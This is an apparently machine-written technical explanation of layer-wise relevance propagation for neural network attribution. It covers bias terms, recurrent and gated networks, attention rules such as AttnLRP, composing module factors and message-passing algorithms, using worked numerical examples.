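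a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = a − b.

For non-negative inputs, y equals their sum until it reaches 1, then stays at 1. The network is saturated at x = (1, 1), where a = 2, b = 1 and y = 1.

The output passes a relevance of 2 to a and −1 to b. Neuron a has no bias and passes 1 to each input. In the forward pass, neuron b received 1 from each input and −1 from its bias, for a total of 1. With the bias in the denominator, each input's share of b is 1/1 = 1, so b passes −1 to each. Each input ends up with 1 − 1 = 0, so the total relevance falls from 1 in the hidden layer to 0 in the input layer.

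Without the bias, each input's share of b is 1/2, so b passes −0.5 to each. Each input then has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The two zeros match the gradient, which is zero at (1, 1) because a small change to either input leaves y at 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the epsilon rule, with the bias in the denominator and a negligible ε, is equivalent to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. In a ReLU network, this is the ordinary gradient. The Julia-XAI software formula also includes the bias in the denominator, so it would return practically zero for both inputs.

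Whether a relevance of zero is wrong depends on what relevance is meant to measure. Setting either input to zero leaves y at 1, so a test that removes inputs one at a time also gives each input 0. But setting both to zero lowers y to 0, so together they account for all of y. Shapley values average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here the first input added raises y from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each input gets 0.5.

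Normalising without the bias thus matches the Shapley values at (1, 1), but this is weak evidence for it. The inputs play identical roles there, so any rule that treats them alike and conserves the total, including the flat rule, must give 0.5 to each. The roles differ at x = (3, 1), where a = 4, b = 3 and y = 1. Normalising without the bias now gives 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 to the first input and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the second. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either input alone is enough to saturate the network.

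Leaving out the bias can also be a mistake. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(0.01x + 5) and x = 1, so its output is 5.01. If the denominator leaves out the bias, x receives all of the relevance, although removing x would lower the output by only 0.01. If the denominator includes the bias, x correctly receives 0.01 of the 5.01.

These cases differ in what the network outputs when every input is zero. The saturating network outputs 0, so its whole score can be divided among the inputs, whereas the single neuron outputs 5, which is most of its score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the reference input it compares against, and that researchers should report them. Leaving out the bias credits the inputs with the whole score, including whatever the network would output if they were all zero. *Explaining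 Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* also gives the bias no relevance, and describes this as a convention chosen to explain predictions by inputs and not by fixed parameters.

Bach and colleagues mention a compromise in which the bias's relevance is redistributed among the inputs. The result depends on how the bias is split. With contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of 4, an equal split gives the inputs shares of 5/8 and 3/8, while a proportional split gives 3/4 and 1/4, the same as ignoring the bias.

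A builder can also keep the bias visible without disturbing the layer totals by treating it as an input that always equals one and converting it like any other input that enters partway up. In the saturating network at (1, 1), the two inputs then receive 0 and the bias of b receives 1. The total is correct, and a reader can see that the relevance went to the bias instead of vanishing. The reader can then decide whether crediting the entire output to a constant makes sense for a network that outputs 0 when its inputs are 0.

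### A recurrent network with one informative step

Xiong and colleagues use the 100-step recurrent network from the previous section to show that normalising helps. The input at each step is one of three states. It is the same state at every step of every sequence except step 80, where it is one of the other two, chosen at random, and that choice determines the correct label. The recurrent layer is linear, and the network classifies every sequence correctly, so an explanation should single out step 80.

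With column normalisation, the alpha-beta rule (α = 1.5, β = 0) assigned far more relevance to step 80 than to any other step. When the normalisation was removed, relevance exploded in the early steps and step 80 no longer stood out.

The relevance explodes because this rule, applied to everything that feeds a hidden neuron, produces columns that sum to 1.5. Each recurrent step therefore multiplies the relevance by 1.5 on the way down. The copied inputs have columns that sum to 1, so relevance doesn't grow as it passes through them. Relevance going to a late input leaves the hidden state for these copies after a few steps, while relevance going to an early input stays in the hidden state much longer. Step 80 is 20 recurrent steps below the final state, so its relevance grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The start of the sequence is 100 steps down, where the factor is about 4 × 10¹⁷.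 An input there would receive more relevance than one at step 80 even if its true share were a hundred trillion times smaller.

If the copies' columns had also summed to 1.5, the constant-sum condition would have held. Every input would have grown by the same factor, and step 80 would have ranked first without normalising. The problem arises from comparing walks that cross different numbers of inflated columns.

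The experiment is therefore good evidence for conserving relevance when inputs enter at different depths, but it doesn't show that the Normalized Relevance Measure improves on rules that already conserve relevance. It compares the measure with an alpha-beta rule set to 1.5 and 0, values that break the requirement Bach and colleagues set when they introduced the rule in 2015. Normalising the columns divides out the 1.5 and leaves the z-plus rule, so the two runs would have been identical if Xiong and colleagues had started with z-plus.

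A large stabiliser is a more realistic worry. If every hidden neuron had a total of 2, the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 would keep about 95 per cent of the relevance at each step. Only about 2 per cent would remain after going back 80 steps to the start of the sequence. The relevance of early inputs would therefore fade instead of exploding, and a reader could easily conclude that the network does not retain them. With an ε of one millionth, the loss over the same 80 steps would be about 0.004 per cent.

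Branches of unequal length can cause the same problem. In the residual block from the previous section, the main branch carried 0.6 of the relevance and the skip connection 0.4, and inputs a and b received 0.8 and 0.2. If the main branch used a rule whose columns each sum to 1.5 and the skip connection copied its relevance unchanged, a would receive 1.0 and b 0.3. Rescaling these at the end to sum to one gives 0.77 and 0.23, which doesn't recover the original split.

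## Dividing relevance at gates and attention

The rules so far divide sums, where removing an input removes only its own term. Many networks also multiply signals. In 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to zero lowers the result by 6, so the two effects add up to 12, twice the total to be divided. Splits of 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 2.4 and 3.6 all conserve the total, and the multiplication alone doesn't determine which is right.

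Shapley values don't give a unique split of the product 2 × 3 = 6, because the split depends on each factor's starting value. If both factors start at zero, each gets 3. If the 2 starts at 1 and the 3 starts at zero, the 2 gets 1.5 and the 3 gets 4.5. If the 2 stays at its actual value and the 3 starts at zero, the 3 gets all 6.

### Gates and signals

In recurrent networks, one factor of a product is usually a gate. A gate is a neuron with an activation between 0 and 1 that multiplies another neuron's activation, the signal, and so controls how much of it gets through. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes three ways to divide the relevance of the product:

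- The signal takes everything and the gate gets zero. This is the LRP-all rule, which Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017.
- The gate and the signal share the relevance in proportion to their values.
- Each gets half.

The proportional rule adds two numbers that the network only multiplies, and their sum can be close to zero. A gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 sum to 0.1, so the shares are 5 and −4, even though their product is only −0.2. Using absolute values removes the instability, but there is still no clear reason to compare the sizes of a gate and a signal.

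LRP-all has better support. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* justifies it by deep Taylor decomposition, which explains a function's value by how far its inputs are from a nearby point where the function is zero. In a standard LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, and the signal is usually a tanh, which is zero when its own input is zero. Changing the signal alone can therefore bring their product to zero, so the signal receives all the relevance. This argument doesn't apply to a network that uses sigmoids for both, because neither factor can reach zero.

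The argument for splitting relevance equally between the two factors is that the product needs both. The rule comes from *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method that traces a delayed reward back to the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* also avoids much of the problem by restricting the LSTM. It fixes one gate at 1 and connects the others only to memory cells, so relevance reaches the input only through the signal. Someone explaining an existing model can't make these changes.

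### The LSTM cell as a module

An LSTM carries a memory c and a hidden state h from each time step to the next. From the previous hidden state and the current input, it computes a candidate value c̃ and three gates: an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o. It then updates both states:

new c = f · old c + i · c̃

new h = o · tanh(new c)

Xiong and colleagues give each time step its own cell module, which takes in the old memory, the old hidden state and the inputs not yet used, and outputs the new memory, the new hidden state and the inputs that remain. It has three internal steps, each with its own propagation matrix:

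1. Compute the gates and the candidate, and copy the old memory.
2. Combine these into the new memory, and copy the output gate.
3. Multiply the tanh of the new memory by the output gate to get the new hidden state, and copy the new memory.

To get LRP-all, Xiong and colleagues set the weight on each block of a matrix to 1 for weighted sums and signals and to 0 for gates, then apply column normalisation as usual. The gates receive no relevance in steps 2 and 3, so they pass none down in step 1. Six of the cell's eight weight matrices feed the gates, so relevance reaches the current input and the old hidden state only through the two that feed the candidate.

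The gates still affect the result, because their values determine how much each signal contributes. Consider an invented cell with a single unit, where f = 0.9, the old memory is 2, i = 0.8 and the candidate is 0.25. The new memory is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, so under LRP-all the old memory gets 0.9 of its relevance and the candidate 0.1. Suppose also that the current input alone sets the three gates and the old hidden state alone sets the candidate. The module factor is then:

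| Input to the cell | New memory, LRP-all | New memory, equal split | New hidden state, LRP-all | New hidden state, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Old hidden state | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Current input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Every column sums to one, but the current input's share of the new hidden state's relevance is zero under one rule and three quarters under the other.

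The equal split also reduces the relevance of old memories, because half of a memory's relevance goes to the forget gate at every step, even if the gate stays almost fully open and the cell stores nothing new. After 20 steps, about one millionth is left, whereas LRP-all would keep all of it. This is a good practical reason to prefer LRP-all in a network that has to retain information over many steps.

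### When the gate decides the output

LRP-all fails when the important information is in the gate. For example, an LSTM might always hold the same value in memory and open its output gate only if the last input is 1. Its output, either that value or zero, then depends entirely on the last input. But when the gate is open, LRP-all gives all the relevance to whatever filled the memory and none to the last input. Splitting relevance equally between the gate and the memory would give the last input half.

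This could happen in the epidemic model from the earlier sections. In the simulation, an infected person infects someone they meet with probability 0.9, or 0.1 if both wear masks. The model updates its memories with a GRU, a simpler variant of the LSTM. Xiong and colleagues use LRP-all for the GRU's gates, so if the trained GRU used the mask feature only to set a gate, the feature would get no relevance from that update.

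Neither rule assigns relevance for closing a gate. Suppose an input drives the forget gate to zero, erasing the old memory, and the cell then stores something new. The product of the forget gate and the old memory is zero, so there is no relevance to divide between them, and the input receives none for the erasure. But without that input, the old memory would have survived and the output could have been quite different. Finding such an effect requires changing the gate and running the model again.

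### Attention and softmax

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and uses attention to move information between them. It computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score of token B for token A is the dot product of A's query and B's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax exponentiates A's scores and divides each exponential by their total, giving positive attention weights that sum to one. A's output is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

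An attention weight acts like a gate on a value. Ali and colleagues (2022) treated it that way in conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which holds the attention weights fixed and passes all relevance to the values. The queries and keys get none, so the explanation leaves out why the model attended where it did.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the weights as well. They divide each output among its weight-value products in proportion to size and sign, then split each product equally, and show that the equal split follows from Shapley values with a starting point of zero. The half that goes to the weights must then pass back through the softmax. For a score xᵢ with attention weight sᵢ, their rule is

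R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σ R(sⱼ)).

This rule doesn't conserve relevance among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N for each even when all the scores are zero, as if it had a hidden bias. They let that bias absorb relevance and count the absorbed relevance as conserved. They say most variants that force the scores to take all the relevance can become numerically unstable.

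Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.1 and 0, giving weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and both values are 4. The output is 4, and the weights receive 1.5 and 0.5 of its relevance. The softmax rule then gives both scores zero. This is sensible because where the model attends makes no difference when the values are equal, but half of the output's relevance has gone to the hidden bias.

When the values differ, adding the same constant to both scores changes the relevance the rule gives them, even though every attention weight, and so the output, stays the same. For example, if the values are 4 and 0, the output is 3 and the scores receive 0.41 and 0. Adding 10 to both scores changes these shares to 4.16 and −3.75.

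It also doesn't fit the Normalized Relevance Measure directly, because the measure requires every column to have a positive sum. The column for each attention weight sums to that token's score minus the weighted average of all the scores. If the scores differ, at least one is below that average, so its column has a negative sum. If they are all equal, every column sums to zero. One could fix this by adding the hidden bias as an extra input that takes the remainder of each column. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by using LRP-all for attention too.

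Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the divisor is a kind of gate computed from the signal itself. Doubling all the activations barely changes the output, so a linear approximation at the current input assigns about 99 per cent of the relevance to a bias. Both CP-LRP and AttnLRP hold the divisor constant and pass the relevance straight through.

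### Tests on transformers

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP by removing tokens in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. The score is the gap between the two curves, and a larger gap means a more faithful explanation. On the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, against 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP. On an image classifier, the rule for ordinary linear layers affected the score far more than the rule for attention. Switching those layers from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19.

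AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP most on Mixtral 8x7b, which uses a softmax to route each token to specialised subnetworks. In a question-answering test, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's extra softmax and gated layers. This suggests that ignoring gates harms attribution more in models with more of them, although the test assumes that the model relies on the words of the answer.

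DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, makes such rules easier to apply to new architectures. Deep learning libraries record a computation as a graph of basic operations to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP attaches a relevance rule to each type of operation, so a new architecture needs no new rules if it uses the same operations. The graph doesn't store every value these rules use. For example, the library discards the inputs to an addition because the gradient doesn't depend on them, but they are needed to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a Promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models.

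Lee and Millan Arias require every operation to pass on as much relevance as it receives. For Flan-T5-large they used AttnLRP's rules, and the softmax rule meets that requirement only if the relevance assigned to the hidden bias is counted. The highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 95 per cent of questions. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46, but in that test it skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final attention product. It also scored higher than an existing LRP library on VGG-16 (1.77 against 1.69), but VGG-16 has no gates. These are good results for a general-purpose tool, but they don't show which gate rule is better.

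### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores from equal splitting depend on how the network groups its multiplications. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The paper confirms the effect in a small attention network without a softmax, where both groupings compute the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

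Treating the three factors as one product would give each a relevance of 8, but this is possible only if both multiplications are in the same module. LRP-all doesn't have this problem as long as the same factor is treated as the signal in both versions.

You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. When the language model BERT classified short film reviews, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. The team suggests that the softmax rule's linear approximation misses the large effect of removing a token entirely. But on longer reviews the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When the team removed tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard for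 products, since it would assign 24 to each factor in the example.

### Revisions in 2026

Later work has not settled on one rule. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) return to treating attention weights as fixed, for image transformers. In their tests, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they sent all of it through the values. On one standard model, the softmax rule located the object better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large.

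Nishankar and colleagues also applied AttnLRP to five newer designs without adding rules for the new layers. The relevance reaching the input was zero in four of them and 3.08 times the output in the fifth. The heatmaps still looked good. In the fifth model, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98 per cent of images, so checking the heatmap alone would have missed the error. They traced the zeros to normalisation layers that lacked a rule. Their own method avoids both failures, but only 13 to 77 per cent of the output's relevance reaches the pixels. They also compared their method with sampled Shapley values, but did not include AttnLRP in that comparison, so it doesn't show which attention rule is more faithful.

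Fixed weights are also common in other methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, another 2026 method, as sending relevance only through the values. Relevance can also be lost before it reaches the gates. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that existing transformer rules leave out the relevance of each token's position, which made up 9 to 22 per cent of the total in three image classifiers.

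AttnLRP's original rules are still in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses them to measure how much a model relies on an image and how much on text. The method then adjusts the model's keys and values during generation to shift relevance towards the image. On a test made up of questions about whether an object is in a picture, this raised one model's average accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent.

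The improvement shows that the relevance scores are useful, but the measured balance between image and text depends on the gate rule. When a word in the question attends to a patch of the image, the word supplies the query and the patch supplies the key and value. CP-LRP gives all the relevance of the product of attention weight and value to the patch, while AttnLRP can give some of it to the word. A module factor for this attention layer would therefore indicate a different reliance on the image under each rule, even if each of its columns summed to one.

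## Multiplying the module factors into relevance for the whole network

Once a builder has chosen the rules inside each module, combining the modules takes only matrix multiplication. In an invented network, a lower module computes h₁ and h₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂, and an upper module computes y from h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, y = 2h₁ + 3h₂.

At x = (1, 1), both hidden neurons equal 4, so h₁ contributes 8 to y and h₂ contributes 12. The upper module's factor is therefore R(h₁|y) = 0.4 and R(h₂|y) = 0.6. In the lower module, x₁ supplies three quarters of h₁ and one quarter of h₂, so R(x₁|h₁) = 0.75 and R(x₁|h₂) = 0.25. Relevance can reach x₁ through either hidden neuron, and its share of y is the sum over both:

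R(x₁|y) = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

The other input gets 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Because this network is linear, we can check the result by writing the output in terms of the inputs, which gives y = 9x₁ + 11x₂. Their shares of 20 are 9/20 = 0.45 and 11/20 = 0.55.

A module factor has to be a matrix because relevance is summed over h₁ and h₂. Summarising the lower module in one number, such as x₁'s average share of 0.5, would give x₁ 0.5 of y. That is too much, because y depends more on h₂, where x₁ matters less. The two matrices also have to list the boundary neurons in the same order. If only one module's code lists h₂ first, the product gives 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. These still add to one, so checking the total doesn't reveal the mistake.

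Real boundaries have many more neurons. In the simulated epidemic, Xiong and colleagues gave each of the 500 people a memory of 10 numbers. The boundary between event processing and embedding therefore has 5,000 memory neurons, plus the copied event features, and the product sums over all of them.

### Why the shares multiply

Conditional relevances chain together like conditional probabilities. For the walk through x₁, h₁ and y,

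R(x₁, h₁, y) = R(x₁|h₁, y) · R(h₁|y) · R(y),

as long as no denominator is zero. The first factor is x₁'s share given everything above it in the walk. Under the backward Markov property only the neuron directly above matters, so R(x₁|h₁, y) becomes R(x₁|h₁). For a longer walk, from an output neuron n₃ down to an input n₀, the same step applies at every layer:

R(n₀, n₁, n₂, n₃) = R(n₀|n₁) · R(n₁|n₂) · R(n₂|n₃) · R(n₃).

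The series law is this formula with the factors grouped by module. Every walk crosses the boundary between two modules at exactly one neuron. The factors below that neuron belong to the lower module, and those above it belong to the upper one. Summing over the neurons inside each module turns each group into a matrix, the module factor, and summing over the boundary neurons multiplies the two matrices. For an LSTM that runs for 100 steps, the result is a product of 100 cell factors.

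Every column of a module factor sums to one, and so does every column of the product.

Matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped, but the grouping changes how many multiplications are needed. With 5,000 neurons on every boundary, multiplying two module factors together takes 125 billion multiplications. Starting from a single output and applying one factor at a time to a list of 5,000 relevances takes 25 million per factor. Computing a complete factor is worthwhile only if someone wants to inspect it or use it for many outputs.

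To score something inside a module, such as a message between two people, the builder passes relevance down to that module's outputs, then layer by layer through the module until it reaches the message.

The joint relevance of x₁ and h₁, the part of y's relevance that runs through both, is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Multiplying their separate shares of y's relevance instead gives 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, which would be right only if x₁ had the same share of both hidden neurons. The direction of a conditional relevance also matters, since R(x₁|h₁) = 0.75 is the fraction of h₁'s relevance that goes to x₁, while R(h₁|x₁) = 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67 is the fraction of x₁'s relevance that came through h₁.

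Multiplying the module factors depends on the Markov property, but joint relevance requires only walk relevances that can be added. Xiong and colleagues suggest that other methods could supply these, for instance by perturbing neurons or taking higher-order derivatives. Sums over walks would still be meaningful, but these walk relevances are not guaranteed to split into a product of shares, and without that product there are no module factors to combine.

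### Branches in parallel

For modules in parallel, Xiong and colleagues define local relevance as the relevance of a partial walk inside one branch divided by the total relevance of that branch. In the residual block from earlier, the main branch held 0.6 of the relevance and passed 0.4 to input a and 0.2 to input b, so its local relevances are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. The skip connection held 0.4 and passed all of it to a, so its local relevance for a is 1.

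To combine the branches, we multiply each branch's input shares by that branch's total and add the results. Input a gets 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and b gets 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, as before. Without the weights, a would get 1.67 and b would get 0.33, which add up to 2 instead of 1.

The parallel law itself contains no weights, because it adds local conditional relevances:

R(lower|upper) = R_main(lower|upper) + R_skip(lower|upper).

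Here "upper" is one output neuron of one branch. To condition on it, we divide one local relevance by another, and the branch total cancels. The neuron belongs to only one branch, so the other term is zero. In matrix form, each branch's factor fills its own block and all other entries are zero. The 0.6 and 0.4 come from the module above, which adds the two branches.

Modules in series all have a total relevance of one, so their totals can't rank them. Parallel branches can have different totals, which give some indication of how much each branch contributed to this output. These totals can also be negative. If two branches output 3 and −1, their totals are 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by −0.5 to get local relevances reverses every sign inside the second branch, so two neurons there with relevances of −0.3 and −0.2 for the whole network have local relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. Anyone who publishes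 local relevances should therefore publish the branch total next to them.

### Passing relevance down instead of listing walks

Xiong and colleagues give a general algorithm for the relevance of any set of neurons, however many layers it spans:

1. Start with the relevance of the output neurons.
2. In each layer that contains chosen neurons, set the relevance of all the others to zero.
3. Multiply by the table of shares to get the relevance in the next layer down, and repeat.
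4. At the lowest layer with chosen neurons, add up their relevance and stop.

In the two-module example, we can find the relevance that passes through both x₁ and h₁ by starting with a relevance of 1 at y, which gives h₁ 0.4 and h₂ 0.6. We then set the relevance of h₂ to zero and multiply by the lower factor, which gives x₁ 0.30 and x₂ 0.10. The relevance through x₁ and h₁ is therefore 0.30. We can stop at the lowest chosen layer because the shares below it add to one, so continuing would only spread the same total over more neurons.

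This is called sum-product message passing, and the messages are the lists of relevances sent from layer to layer. They are unrelated to the messages between people in a temporal graph network. The algorithm saves work by adding the relevance of walks that meet at a neuron before continuing, since those walks have the same possible continuations to the inputs. One of the networks in the May paper classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. About 25.7 million walks lead from one output to the inputs, but passing the relevance down takes 233,600 multiplications. Another hidden layer of 128 neurons would multiply the number of walks by 128 but add 16,384 multiplications.

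In 2022, Xiong and colleagues measured the saving on graph networks of different depths, for a subgraph of five nodes:

| Interaction layers | Listing all walks | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 224 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 5 | 6,070 ms | 6.4 ms |
| 7 | 142,000 ms | 9.8 ms |

They also adapted a shortcut that uses a deep learning library's automatic differentiation for most of the computation. The forward pass multiplies each layer's input by the modified weights of the propagation rule, then rescales the result to match the true activation. The gradient calculation treats the rescaling ratio as a constant, so the gradient follows the propagation rule. A mask blocks the gradient at nodes outside the chosen set. Multiplying the gradient by the input and summing the chosen entries then gives the relevance of the set.

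The modular method doesn't use this shortcut yet, and it can be slow. On a network with 468,558 political events, Xiong and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to explain one prediction, and passing the relevance down took 18 of those minutes. They estimate that removing each event in turn and rerunning the model would take 325 days. On small graphs of about 50 events, however, removal took 1 second and the modular method took 3.5.

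Negative shares make it harder to find the single most relevant walk, though they cause no trouble in these sums. The standard fast search keeps only the largest partial product at each neuron. If two partial walks have products of 2 and −3, it keeps the 2. A later share of −1 then turns the kept walk into −2, while the discarded one would have reached 3. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, ignore the signs and search for the largest absolute relevance. The first walk found may be the most negative one in the network, so they group the remaining walks by where each first departs from it, search each group, and continue until they have enough positive walks. With the gamma rule at γ = 0.2 or more, over half of the top walks were positive, so they rarely had to find more than twice as many walks as they wanted.

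Their exact search applies to walks through single neurons. When each node consists of many neurons, the best sequence of nodes can differ from the one the best neuron walk passes through, because many weak neuron walks can add up to a strong walk through nodes. To find the best sequence of nodes, they average over the neurons, which gives an approximate answer. The same problem arises in searching for the strongest route through groups of neurons, such as people's memories.

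### When relevance cancels

A second invented network shows what happens when the relevance passing through a neuron cancels to zero:

g₁ = h₁ + h₂, g₂ = h₁, y = g₁ − g₂.

At h = (1, 1), g₁ is 2, g₂ is 1 and y is 1, so g₁ has a relevance of 2 and g₂ has −1. Half of g₁'s relevance goes to each of h₁ and h₂, and all of g₂'s goes to h₁. The joint relevances are:

| | g₁ | g₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
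| h₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The zero for h₁ is reasonable because y simplifies to h₂, so changing h₁ has no effect on y. But both routes through h₁ are active, and cutting the connection from h₁ to g₂ would raise y from 1 to 2.

The downward product still gives the correct joint relevances in this case. It uses only R(h₁|g₁) = 0.5 and R(h₁|g₂) = 1, which it multiplies by 2 and −1 respectively.

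Conditioning upward fails here because R(g₁|h₁), the fraction of h₁'s relevance that came through g₁, would be 1/0. Xiong and colleagues set a conditional relevance to zero when its denominator is zero, but multiplying that zero by h₁'s relevance gives 0, and the joint relevance is 1. Near-cancellation is also a problem. If g₂ were 0.9h₁, the upward fractions for g₁ and g₂ would be 10 and −9.

Local relevance fails for the same reason. The part of the network consisting of h₁, g₁ and g₂ has a total relevance of 1 − 1 = 0, and we can't divide by zero. A parallel branch whose outputs have relevance 1 and −1 has the same problem, but its table of shares still works. A builder should therefore store the table and calculate local relevances only for display, when the total is well away from zero.

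The zero convention can also cause errors when relevance is passed down to lower layers. Suppose the network has an input layer below h, with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. All of h₁'s relevance goes to x₁, so the entry in the table is 1. Code that calculates this entry by dividing the joint relevance of x₁ and h₁ by the relevance of h₁ gets 0/0 and returns 0. The joint relevance of x₁ and g₁ then comes out as 0 when it should be 1. The error doesn't show in the input scores, because x₁ gets 0 either way. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising the raw contributions to define the shares between neighbouring layers, and an implementation should do the same.

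Cancellation also occurs in trained models. In the simulated epidemic, Xiong and colleagues explained the prediction that person 199 was infected. The true chain of infection ran from person 1 to person 482 at step 5, then to person 226 at step 39 and to person 199 at step 77. One of these three meetings had negative relevance by itself, so a list of only the meetings with positive relevance would have omitted a link in the chain. The joint relevance of all three, which counts only walks that pass through a message from each meeting, was 1.1251. This was the highest value for any three meetings, followed by 0.7277.

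The chain's joint relevance of 1.1251 exceeds both one and the relevance of one of its three meetings, which a joint probability could never do. It exceeds one because the walks that miss at least one of the meetings sum to −0.1251. It exceeds the relevance of the negatively scored meeting because the other walks through that meeting are negative enough to outweigh the chain. The score doesn't mean that the chain explains more than the whole prediction.

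### What existing methods compute

Every LRP method with normalised shares computes the relevance of some set of walks, so the methods differ only in which walks they include. Xiong and colleagues identified the set for several methods, and the table applies their results to the two-module example. For the methods designed for graphs, x₁ and h₁ represent one node in two successive layers, and x₂ and h₂ represent another.

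| Method | Walks from y that it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LRP, for x₁ | Those that end at x₁ | 0.45 |
| Concept relevance, for h₁ | Those that pass through h₁ | 0.40 |
| Concept relevance propagation, for x₁ and h₁ | Those that pass through h₁ and end at x₁ | 0.30 |
| Subgraph relevance, for the first node | Those that stay in the node in both layers | 0.30 |
| Symbolic XAI, for the first node | Those that visit the node at least once | 0.55 |

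When one output holds all the relevance, the joint and conditional versions of these quantities are equal. With several outputs, standard LRP gives the conditional relevance R(x₁|y) if the chosen output y starts with a relevance of 1, and the joint relevance R(x₁, y) if y starts with its share of the total relevance.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces concept relevance propagation. The method addresses a common weakness of heatmaps, which mark the image regions that affected a prediction but not the features the classifier detected there. It maps only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel in a hidden layer, such as one that responds to fur. To find out what the channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it has the most relevance for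 a class. They prefer relevance to activation because a channel can be strongly active without affecting the prediction.

Achtibat and colleagues call their maps "concept-conditional" and write them as R(x|θ), where θ stands for the chosen class and channels. In the terms used here, these maps show joint relevance, because the method never divides by the channel's own relevance. It passes relevance down from the class to the hidden layer, sets every other channel to zero and continues to the input. For h₁ in the example, the map has 0.30 at x₁ and 0.10 at x₂, which add up to h₁'s relevance of 0.4. A conditional map would have 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to one. Achtibat and colleagues rely on the map adding up to the channel's relevance when they sum it to find out how much the channel contributed to the prediction.

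A channel's joint and conditional maps differ only in scale. The scale matters when comparing channels, because a channel with 1 per cent of the relevance would have as bright a conditional map as a channel with 50 per cent. Unlike conditional maps, the joint maps for all the channels in a layer also add up to the ordinary LRP map.

Masking also works for groups of units. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses it on a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 types of cell, and maps the part of the prediction that passes through a cluster of units. In one of the paper's simulations, half of the units that the network used responded to patterns with no effect on the true outcome, and ranking units by relevance picked these about as often as the other half. The relevance scores correctly reflected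 the network's use of those units, but a high score is not evidence that a unit has learned something true about the world.

Achtibat and colleagues also trace concepts down to lower layers. In VGG-16, they follow a channel that responds to animals on branches to lower channels for wood and colourful feathers. Xiong and colleagues point out that choosing the most relevant channel in one layer and then the most relevant one below it is a greedy search, which can miss the strongest pair. Suppose one upper channel holds 0.6 of the relevance and divides it equally between two lower channels, while another holds 0.4 and passes it all to one lower channel. The greedy search picks the 0.6 channel first and finds a pair that carries 0.3 of the relevance, so it misses the pair that carries 0.4.

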